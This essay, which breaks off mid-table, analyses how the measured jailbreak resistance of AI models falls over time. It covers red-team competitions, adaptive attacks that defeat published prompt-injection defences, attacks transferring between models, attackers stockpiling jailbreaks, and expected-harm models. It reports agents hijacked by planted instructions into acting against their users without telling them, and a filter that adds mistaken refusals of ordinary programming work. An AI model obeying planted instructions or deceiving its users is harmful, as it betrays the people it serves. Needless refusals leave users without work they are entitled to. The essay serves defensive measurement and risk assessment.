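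The researchers kept 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, two of which hadn't been in the competition. With one query per behaviour, the attacks got models to break their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten queries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones. Someone with that collection would need no skill, so the best entrants' results may be a better guide than the average entrant's to what a novice can do after a leak.

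### People and programs

In early comparisons, human red-teamers did better than automated ones. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that humans who spread an attack over several messages broke defences that had withstood single-message automated attacks. Because the humans could send more messages, the result doesn't show whether they succeeded through skill or because the conversations were longer.

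A year later the evidence was more mixed. *AIRTBench* (2025) tested language models on 70 puzzles from an online security platform, ranging from fooling a model with altered inputs to recovering its training data. Solving a puzzle reveals a hidden piece of text, so no judge has to decide what counts as a success. The best models solved up to 61% of the puzzles and were over 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on some hard ones, according to the summary in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026).

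The speed figure leaves out the puzzles that the models failed to solve. If a person takes three days to solve each of two puzzles, and a program solves the first in a minute but fails to solve the second, the speed ratio describes only the first. An attacker who needs the second solved has to hire the person.

Newer studies give AI agents more of the work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes an agent that organises the testing while a person decides on the strategy. According to its subtitle, this cuts the time needed from weeks to hours. Some of the time saved probably comes from setting up and running tests, which is slow work but isn't what makes an attack hard to invent. The red-teaming agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) attacks other agents and revises its attempts as it goes. In simulated customer-management software, it typically succeeded within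 two to five rounds.

People still seem to help most when a task requires knowledge that the AI system lacks. The best recent comparison comes from hacking contests, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), fully autonomous agents recognised the general structure of the hardest challenge but often failed to act on the details, and problems with their computing environment stopped them from going further. A team of people working with an AI system solved the whole first part. The advantage depended on what people contributed. On another occasion, a team that only pasted in the challenge text did no better than the autonomous agents.

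Programs have the advantage when an attack needs a huge number of attempts. OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed dollar per hour, that is over $700,000, or about fifty times FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 for the same family of models. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in hours, but this doesn't show that experts outperform automated search at lower cost. OpenAI was fixing weaknesses as testers reported them, so the two efforts may have faced different versions, and the experts' hours don't include their years of practice.

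The division between human and automated red-teamers is also fading. Some participants in Anthropic's first bounty used language models to help write attacks. In the test of the final system, participants sent 198,000 queries in 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute. Few people could type and read that fast, so many of the queries probably came from scripts. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It isn't clear that many serious attackers will work without such tools, though the forecast about human attackers assumes they will.

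A human expert's result represents people with similar skill, while an automated red-teamer's result represents anyone who has a copy of the program and can pay to run it. Running a thousand copies also differs from hiring a thousand people, because the copies share the same blind spots. Suppose a program can find the weakness in only half of all targets, and has a 10% chance of finding it per run on those. A hundred runs on each target will break almost all of that half and none of the rest. A hundred people with varied backgrounds might each have a lower chance of success but together break more targets.

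### Who takes part, and how they behave

Prizes attract some attackers and put off others. Excluding survey payments, Anthropic's first bounty paid just under $20 per estimated hour, and its public demonstration averaged about $15 per hour across the 339 people who answered a question, most of whom received nothing. A professional would accept those odds only if they expected to do much better than average, enjoyed the work or wanted publicity. Someone who already had a working jailbreak might earn more by selling it privately, and would then not appear in the results.

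Prizes also affect what people look for. In the first bounty, participants were paid once they got an answer with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly reworded questions until they looked innocent, or drew out very long answers that happened to match the grading criteria. These reports exploited the scoring as much as the filters, whereas a real attacker needs an answer that helps him, whatever its score.

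Screening red-team applicants for ethics is prudent because the work involves dangerous requests. It also excludes the kind of people the filters are meant to stop. This might not matter if ethics and jailbreaking skill are unrelated, but nobody has tested that, and people willing to spend months on a harmful plan may well be more persistent.

Participants may also know things that a real attacker wouldn't, which can make the results overstate the risk. Anthropic told participants how its prototype was designed and which of their answers had passed. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to test an answer by following it, which is slower and more dangerous. Gray Swan instead hid the names of its models so that entrants couldn't look up known weaknesses.

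People also get better at attacking models during a test. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 late in the competition, when the entrants had already practised for weeks, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Testers can reduce this effect by giving each participant the targets in a random order.

Finally, people in a bounty can fail as often as they like without losing their accounts. If the person who spent 30 hours on Anthropic's final system worked at the average rate, he sent about 3,400 messages. A provider that closed each account after 50 suspicious messages might have forced him to open 68 accounts. Real attackers who fear losing their accounts will probably send fewer messages and choose them more carefully, or practise on a downloaded model first. A developer could measure the effect by giving half the participants in its next bounty accounts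 that close after a fixed number of blocked messages, and comparing how far each half gets.

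## How measured resistance falls as attacks adapt

Red-teamers can report only on the attacks they manage to devise. Six months later, someone may break the same target in a tenth of the time. Here, "decay" means a fall in the measured resistance of a target that hasn't changed.

### What testers had found and what was true

Let *K*(*t*) be the set of attacks that testers know of at date *t*. Let *E<sub>a</sub>*(*t*) be the effort that a stated kind of attacker would need at that date to break the target with attack *a*, including the work of inventing any part that isn't public. Measured resistance is the smallest of these efforts:

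$$M(t)=\min_{a\in K(t)}E_a(t)$$

A new attack can lower this minimum or leave it the same. If one team breaks a target in seven hours and a later team needs ten, the minimum is still seven. So the measured resistance of an unchanged target can't rise unless attacks start to require more effort, for instance because a company withdraws a tool that attackers relied on.

True resistance is the same minimum taken over all possible attacks, including those nobody has thought of. Nobody can calculate it, but it is never higher than measured resistance. Suppose an expert could exploit a weakness in a chatbot in two hours, but the red team misses it and takes seven hours using another attack. When someone finds the weakness a year later, measured resistance drops from seven hours to two, although true resistance was never more than two hours. If a new program then lets the same expert break the chatbot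 in one hour, measured resistance drops again, partly because the tools available to attackers have changed.

Some of the fall in measured resistance comes only from repeating the test. The record is the shortest time any test took to jailbreak the model, so a record from ten tests will usually be lower than one from a single test, even if the attacks haven't improved. Testers should therefore report the number of attempts along with the record.

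Measured resistance can fall by luck, but it also falls when attackers adapt their methods to a defence, someone publishes an attack, attacking models improve, or an attack on another target also works on the one being tested. These causes change the resistance curve in different ways.

### Attacks fitted to a defence

Researchers working on image classifiers learned about attacks fitted to a particular defence years before chatbots became common. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how defences against doctored images were published at leading conferences, then repeatedly broken by variants of simple, known attacks. Training a classifier on a fixed set of doctored images protected it only briefly, while training it on images newly doctored at each training step worked better, at least against that type of doctoring.

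Nasr and colleagues suspected that people who defend language models were repeating the mistake of testing against old lists of attacks or weak automated ones. They took 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with a method chosen to suit it. The automated methods all generate attacks, score the target's responses and revise the most promising attempts. Against most of the 12 defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

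Only two of the 12 defences are meant to stop jailbreaks. One adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and the adaptive attack beat it 98% of the time. The other retrains the model on examples of attacks, and the adaptive attack beat it every time. The remaining ten mainly address planted instructions, where an outsider hides text in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it acts against its user. Jailbreak defences also need testing against adaptive attacks, but the percentages for planted instructions aren't jailbreak rates.

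The appendix gives results for several defences placed around the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in about 80 scenarios with planted instructions:

| Defence | Success of one fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
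| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The last column shows how much effort the attacks took, which the team didn't set out to measure. It assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence at all. PIGuard, a filter, raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46. The real increase is larger, because the median leaves out the 29% of scenarios in which the search found no successful attack within 800 queries. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, which few companies would accept.

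Spotlighting, a defence that only adds text to the prompt, seems to have made another model, GPT-5 Mini, more resistant in tests by Nasr and colleagues. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% with Spotlighting, a gap that is probably too wide to be chance. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that defences of this kind give no extra robustness. The fixed attack succeeded in 0% of scenarios either way, so a static test would have revealed neither the undefended model's vulnerability nor any benefit from Spotlighting.

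The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares one program with the best result from a large group. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one beat the search, succeeding in 75%, and two did worse.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar jump when it updated an existing test. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments, also with planted instructions, on agents running Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The success rate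 rose from 11% for the strongest old attack to 81% for the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they were not designed for.

Repeating attacks also helped the attackers, but less. Across five malicious tasks that varied widely in difficulty, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25 attempts.

On a resistance curve, a fixed attack's success rate levels off once the attack has succeeded on every case it can. An attack fitted to its target levels off at a higher rate. CAISI's agent was equally easy to hijack in the tests that measured 11% and 81% success, so the whole difference came from measuring its vulnerability more accurately.

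### An expert's attack in a novice's hands

Publication matters mostly to people who couldn't have invented the attack. Suppose a share *q* of novices come across a published jailbreak and can use it. Their new curve, once they have had time to copy it, is

$$F_{\text{new}}(e)=q+(1-q)\,F_{\text{old}}(e)$$

If *q* is 60% and novices previously had almost no chance, the curve jumps to 60% within minutes and then stays nearly flat. Experts who already had their own attack gain little.

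FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, and the model refused every harmful request that the team sent undisguised. According to *Security Stress Test*, an attack posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then succeeded on 100% of requests and took about 15 minutes of the attacker's time. The team also developed two attacks of its own, which took 45 and 150 minutes and each succeeded on 99.6% of requests.

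Measured resistance was therefore 15 minutes, and it was probably that low at release, because the attack was older than the model. FAR.AI describes the attackers as low-skill, but it timed its own red-teamers. The description is fair for the copied attack, though a beginner might have needed much longer than 45 minutes to develop one of the others.

The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. CAISI had estimated in April that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best models, so anyone who had saved the old jailbreak text could now use it on a model close to the best of the previous summer. Some severity scales score how easily other people can find an attack, which they call discoverability. That may matter more here than how long the attack took to invent.

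### Better attacking models

A better attacking model can lower measured resistance without any new idea. The search that Nasr and colleagues ran used a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write and revise its attacks, and anyone could run the same program with a newer model. If the new one does the same work with a *k*th of the effort, the curve keeps its height but shrinks sideways:

$$F_{\text{new}}(e)=F_{\text{old}}(k\,e)$$

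With *k* = 4, a seven-hour attack takes an hour and 45 minutes. The attacker may also succeed at attacks that used to fail. On the capability-gap curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted, each additional logit of attacker capability multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6.

A better tool lowers both true and measured resistance, because nobody could have used it at the time of the original test, whereas a fitted attack lowers only measured resistance. These effects are hard to tell apart when the attackers also change. A cleaner experiment would keep one target frozen and give comparable attackers either last year's attacking model or this year's.

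### Attacks borrowed from other targets

An attacker may also start with a jailbreak that worked elsewhere. The formula for publication also applies here, with *q* as the chance that the borrowed jailbreak works.

The best data on this chance come from another competition on planted instructions. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without telling the user. The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model.

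The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP!* (2025), a study of web agents, found the same asymmetry: attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5 worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that had succeeded against DeepSeek-R1. For jailbreaks specifically, the survey *SoK* reports an average transfer rate of about 43% for the best method.

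A developer's test result can therefore go out of date when someone breaks another company's model. The greatest threat to a weak model comes from people attacking the strongest one. Dziemian and colleagues caution that entrants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which may have made transfer look easier than it is for an unmodified attack.

One person can find an attack that works across many scenarios and models. One entrant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 began to accumulate much faster when entrants found templates of this kind.

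A failed replay is weak evidence that an attack has stopped working. Many of the 2,679 attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had come from. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each prompt and found that, for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from complete failure to complete success. Anyone checking whether an old jailbreak still works should try it many times.

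### What patches and retraining restore

Measured resistance can rise again after a patch, retraining or a new filter. If a patch blocks only the easiest attack, resistance rises to the effort that the next easiest attack requires. If DeepSeek had been able to block the copied attack on V4-Pro, measured resistance would have risen from 15 minutes to 45. Blocking the 45-minute attack too would have raised it to 150 minutes. DeepSeek could block these attacks on its own servers, but not on downloaded copies.

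Developers of closed models can patch their safeguards, but not all do so quickly. Gleave's organisation tests models for several leading companies, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute the severity of reports, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act at all.

Newer models tend to resist older attacks better. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates on the newer ones, although larger models were sometimes easier to jailbreak because they could follow more complicated disguises. In the replay by Dziemian and colleagues, the same attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, so nobody had tailored an attack to it. The 16% is comparable to CAISI's 11%, which was measured before the red team started work.

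Retraining a model may change which attacks work best on it without removing them. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models. Some pairs shared a pretraining run, the long initial training on text, and differed only in the order of their safety training. Others came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs.

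Retraining from scratch may be a weaker defence than it appears from the 27% figure. In the same study, the tenth of prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from a separate training run 93% as often. An attacker who kept his ten best jailbreaks would probably still have several good ones after the model was retrained. The models had only a billion parameters, and the automatic judge mistook many refusals for compliance, so the exact figures may not hold for large commercial models.

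### From seven hours to one, with a patch

In an invented example, an expert needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for a newly released chatbot, and several novices each give up after 40 hours.

| Month | What happens | Least effort for an expert | Least effort for a novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer tests the chatbot at release | 7 hours | more than 40 hours |
| 2 | Another team fits an attack to the chatbot's filter | 3 hours | more than 40 hours |
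| 4 | Someone posts that attack online | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 5 | The developer patches the filter | 4 hours | more than 40 hours |
| 8 | A better attacking model comes out | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| 11 | An expert adapts an attack on a rival chatbot and keeps it private | 1 hour | 12 hours |

The target didn't change between months 0 and 4, so the three-hour attack would have worked at release. The seven-hour figure was accurate for what the first team had done. As far as anyone had tested, the patch fully restored the novices' figure. It brought the expert's back only to four hours, because he could modify the blocked attack faster than he could start again.

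If the developer had tested at release and again in month 5, just after the patch, it would have measured resistance of seven hours and then four hours. Neither test would have revealed that for a month in between, anybody could break the chatbot in 15 minutes. Most of the harm caused by novices would probably have happened in that month. The developer also wouldn't know about the one-hour attack in month 11, so its own measured resistance would still be two hours.

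### Jailbreaks that attackers keep for later

The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that private attacks like the one in month 11 may be common. Using a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to find and patch it. Because models are becoming more capable, the same jailbreak might also be worth more next year. A patient attacker may therefore save it, and testers who study only the attacks they see will overestimate how well current safeguards work.

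The essay turns this into a small model. If a jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, the chance that it still works after a delay of Δ months is 2<sup>−Δ/*h*</sup>. If models double in capability every τ months, and each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today, waiting multiplies its value by 1 + Δ/τ. The expected value is

$$U(\Delta)=2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

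Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

$$\Delta^{*}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau\right\}$$

The essay uses 4.3 months for τ. That comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete. With this value, the model gives these results:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it today |
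|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

The doubling time is the only measured input, and it describes task length, not the profit from misusing a model. METR's newer estimate, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months, which would lengthen each positive delay by less than a month. The half-life is an assumption. The essay mentions an estimate of about five years for secret flaws in ordinary software, but developers can retrain or replace a chatbot much more often than that.

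Google released the two Gemini models about eight months apart, and the success rate of the same attacks fell from 45% on the earlier model to 16% on the later one. If that decline were typical, a very rough estimate of the half-life would be 5.4 months, and the best delay would be about three and a half months. But those attacks involved planted instructions and had been used in a competition. A jailbreak that its owner has never shown anyone might last longer.

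If a jailbreak has a half-life of six months, waiting raises its expected value by only about 22% but carries a 40% risk of getting nothing. An attacker who needs money now, or who worries about being caught while waiting, would use the jailbreak at once. The case for waiting is strong only if jailbreaks last a year or more.

The result also depends heavily on how the jailbreak's value grows with capability. If the value doubled each time capability doubled, instead of rising by a fixed amount, an attacker with a half-life longer than τ should wait forever, and one with a shorter half-life shouldn't wait at all. The essay says that growth could be faster or slower than it assumes.

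Another problem with the formula is that it gives a jailbreak the same half-life whether the attacker uses it daily or never. If that were true, he should use it now and again later. He has to choose between the two only if he can use it just once or if using it reveals it to defenders. Even then, an attacker who sends a few careful messages a month may be able to use it now and still have it later.

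The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks but offers no direct evidence. Many skilled people may also have had no reason to try jailbreaks yet, because current models can't do what they need. Either way, the release of a much more capable model could bring out attacks that testers have never seen, and measured resistance could fall within days.

### How long a result stays current

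Certifiers of smartcards and other secure products have had to decide how long a test result stays valid. Common Criteria certificates once had no expiry date. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021), a policy from the scheme's development board, now makes them valid for five years by default, but says this is for administrative convenience. Technically, a certificate is valid only on the day of issue, because nobody can predict how attacks will develop.

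A five-year validity period would be far too long for a chatbot. If the effort needed to break one halved every six months (an invented rate), seven hours of effort would fall to under an hour after a year and a half and to about 25 seconds after five years. Even for hardware, the period is a compromise. Eurosmart (2022), a trade association for digital security companies, notes that identity documents are usually valid for ten years, so their makers must renew the certificates several times.

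In the EU's version of the scheme, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) lets a certificate holder request a new assessment of an unchanged product when the threats have changed. The same laboratory reuses the results that still apply and concentrates on the attacks. ENISA also urges laboratories to use the latest methods for rating smartcard attacks, even in draft form. AI developers could copy the reassessment procedure by rerunning old attacks on a chatbot automatically and having experts work on new ones.

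The rules on product changes would be harder to copy. Products sold under a certificate must be strictly identical to the one the laboratory tested, while a company may adjust a chatbot's filters at any time. However, the EU scheme lets a company release a patch for a critical weakness while the laboratory is still evaluating it, if the certificate covers the company's patching process and the company submits the patch within five working days. An AI developer could likewise release an urgent fix before the new test is finished, and mark the old resistance figure as out of date until then.

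Some testers of AI systems already work on a shorter cycle. Dziemian and colleagues hope to update their results every quarter through new competitions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* supports such contests because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailoring them to particular targets. The UK AI Security Institute also ties new tests to events, including major changes to a system and the discovery of new ways around safeguards. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose that developers keep estimating the risk while a model is in use.

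Developers need both a time limit and a list of events that make a resistance figure expire. A time limit alone would have missed the leaked attack in the invented history, and relying only on events would miss attacks that nobody reveals. A figure should expire when the target changes, when someone publishes an attack that works on it or on a more robust model, or when a clearly better attacking model appears. Without any such event, three months seems a reasonable limit at the current pace, though no study has measured decay well enough to justify a precise number. In July 2026, FAR.AI found that no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol cost less than an estimated $14,000. Under this rule, that finding would have expired by the end of October at the latest.

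## From resistance to expected harm

Even an up-to-date resistance figure is only part of a risk estimate. An expert may be able to break a chatbot in an hour, but no harm follows if no expert tries, if the answers are useless, or if the provider notices and the police arrive in time. For several groups of attackers, the expected harm in a year is

$$H=\sum_g N_g\,m_g\,p_g\,(1-d_g)\,w_g$$

where *N<sub>g</sub>* is the number of people in group *g* who try, *m<sub>g</sub>* is how many attempts each makes in a year, and *p<sub>g</sub>* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If it does, *d<sub>g</sub>* is the chance that someone stops the attacker before he does any damage, and *w<sub>g</sub>* is the harm he causes otherwise. Better safeguards mainly lower *p*, which FAIR calls susceptibility. Red-teaming says little about the other four.

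### A thousand attempts in a year

Suppose a chatbot faces 1,000 attempts a year and nobody catches the attackers. One unit of harm is the harm an average novice does with a successful jailbreak.

| Group | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 900 | 1% | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Practised users | 90 | 20% | 18 | 5 | 90 |
| Experts | 10 | 80% | 8 | 50 | 400 |
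| **Total** | **1,000** | **3.5%** | **35** | | **499** |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 3.5%. Experts make 1% of the attempts but cause about 80% of the expected harm. Changing one input at a time shows that the ASR and the total expected harm are only loosely connected.

| Change | ASR | Expected harm | Experts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 499 | 80% |
| Twice as many novice attempts | 2.3% | 508 | 79% |
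| Novices succeed half as often | 3.1% | 495 | 81% |
| Experts succeed half as often | 3.1% | 299 | 67% |
| Twice as many expert attempts | 4.3% | 899 | 89% |
| An expert's success does 10 units of harm | 3.5% | 179 | 45% |
| Someone stops half the successful experts in time | 3.5% | 299 | 67% |
| A leaked jailbreak lets 60% of novices and practised users succeed | 60% | 1,210 | 33% |

A filter that halves the experts' success rate prevents 40% of the harm, and one that halves the novices' success rate prevents 1%. The two filters look almost equally good if the developer measures only attack success rate (ASR). Doubling the number of novices lowers the ASR but slightly increases the harm.

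Because the experts' factors are multiplied together, halving any one of them removes the same 40%. But some factors are more uncertain than others. The experts' success rate can rise only from 80% to 100%, which would add 100 units, while the number of experts and the harm each one does could each be ten times what the developer assumed.

The leak in the last row multiplies the ASR by 17 but the harm by only 2.4, because the table assumes that a novice with a jailbreak still does only a novice's level of harm. If the model also supplied the missing expertise, so that each success did 5 units of harm, the total would be 3,370.

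Catching an attacker can also prevent later attempts. Suppose the ten expert attempts come from two people who each plan five, and the provider has a 30% chance of catching and permanently excluding a person after each attempt. Each person then makes about 2.8 attempts on average, and total harm falls from 499 to about 321, even if the provider never prevents the harm from the attempt it detects. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives this kind of monitoring as the reason the company keeps customers' Claude Fable 5 data for 30 days.

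### Are jailbroken answers worse?

The harm from a success depends partly on whether the model answers as well as it would have without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found that it often didn't. Since few people can grade bomb instructions, they trained or instructed models to refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. They defined the tax as the share of accuracy lost:

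$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unrestricted model}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy of the unrestricted model}}$$

Refusals don't count towards the jailbroken accuracy, so the jailbreak tax measures only how good the model's answers are when it gives them. Some of the eight attacks tested barely reduced accuracy, while one that rewrites the request cut it by up to 92% in mathematics.

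Jailbreaks can make a model less accurate, but this is less reassuring for developers than it could have been in 2025, because stronger models lose less accuracy. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that encoded the question, which the weaker models often failed to decode. Stronger models have come out since, and they probably lose even less.

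The average also matters less than the best available attack. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and 92% to 100% of the method's harmful biology requests got past the filters on the three protected models. That test used only 25 requests, but no other jailbreak came close to evading the filters so often with so little loss of accuracy.

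Even a small tax might matter in a long project. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the unrestricted model gets each one right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task 36% of the time. A tax of 7.7% on each step cuts that to 7%, while a tax of 2% cuts it to 24%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that errors compound in this way. In a preliminary test with the model acting as an agent, a selection of jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. However, an attacker who can check each step would catch some of the mistakes and ask again.

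The study tests one company's models on harmless questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat current filters. But it still seems right in advising developers not to count on bad answers to keep the risk down unless they have tested that model, with that jailbreak, on that kind of task.

### A safety case built on time

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues wrote an example in which the developer of a hypothetical chatbot has to show that expected harm stays below a threshold. The example covers novices, defined as people with little experience in the harmful field and less than $30,000, who spend at least two weeks on an attempt.

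Specialists first write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Each red-teamer then tries to get them answered, which gives a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

Account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer only simulates them in the main test, telling a red-teamer when he would have lost his account and adding a penalty to his time. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods the team can't try. These penalties could be large. If the person who broke Anthropic's final system in 30 hours had needed 67 replacement accounts, at two hours each, the bans would have added 134 hours.

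The time lost to safeguards then goes into what the paper calls an uplift model. For any version of the chatbot, the yearly risk is

$$R=a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the harm from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success after time *t*. The added risk is *R* with the safeguarded chatbot minus *R* without it. (The printed formula for the risk without it uses the curve for an unguarded chatbot, evidently by mistake, since the paper defines a separate curve.)

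In a hypothetical case, 100 people try each year, and the safeguards triple the time each piece of work takes. Someone with three months to spend gets as far as he would have in one month with an unguarded chatbot.

| Time the person will spend | People | Success without the chatbot | With it unguarded | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
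| 12 months | 10 | 2% | 20% | 7% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.2** | **4.1** | **1.0** |

The unguarded chatbot adds 3.9 successes a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.8. Multiplying by *D* gives the added harm.

The developer also has to plan for the risk rising after release. In the example, it keeps red-teaming, watches for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and promises to bring the risk back down within a month of seeing it rise, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues check that promise by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because people who have just obtained the jailbreak still need time to finish their projects, so responding within a month is fast enough. That would be far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days, and the paper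 leaves such cases unsolved.

The red team measures only one of these inputs, the time lost to safeguards. Experts estimate how many people try, how long they persist, how much harm they do and how well they would manage without the chatbot. The experts also use tests of the model's abilities to estimate the unguarded curve. In the invented case, if 20 people instead of 10 were willing to spend a year, and 50 instead of 60 gave up after a month, the added successes would rise from 0.8 to 1.3 with no change in the red team's results.

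Expert judgement also supports the claim that the chatbot adds significant risk only by helping novices. In the example of a thousand attempts, counting only novices would miss 98% of the harm. The two examples define novices differently, so the 98% isn't a criticism of the paper's figures, but a developer who copies the method should put a lot of work into justifying the claim about novices.

Some of the simplifications err on the side of caution. For example, the simulation assumes that a ban only delays an attacker, though in practice the police might intervene and end the project. It also assumes that a leaked jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which could lead it to underestimate the risk. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that results which depend heavily on its details deserve caution.

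### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a government and Anthropic had to decide how bad one jailbreak was, without an agreed method. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received an order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. The company couldn't check nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone.

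According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company understood that someone had asked Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that withdrawing a product over such a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

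The Amazon researchers' report on their jailbreak alarmed the administration, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's first statement did not mention the code for exploiting a flaw, which the company acknowledged later. But every other model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

Outside testers had made more progress than the term "narrow jailbreak" implies. On the day of release, Xander Davies of AISI wrote that his team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions and had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak yet but that someone probably would. It also makes the government's worry easier to understand, whatever the merits of the Amazon report.

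The government let a small group of organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also causes more mistaken refusals during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. A few days before the controls were lifted, Fortune (2026) noted that outsiders did not know what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome.

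The two sides may not have disagreed much about what the model did. Anthropic repeatedly emphasized what it added beyond other models, which attackers could already use for the same work.

### Anthropic's severity scale

After the models returned, Anthropic published the details of its draft severity scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with partners including Amazon. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

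| Axis | What it measures | What gets a low or high score |
|---|---|---|
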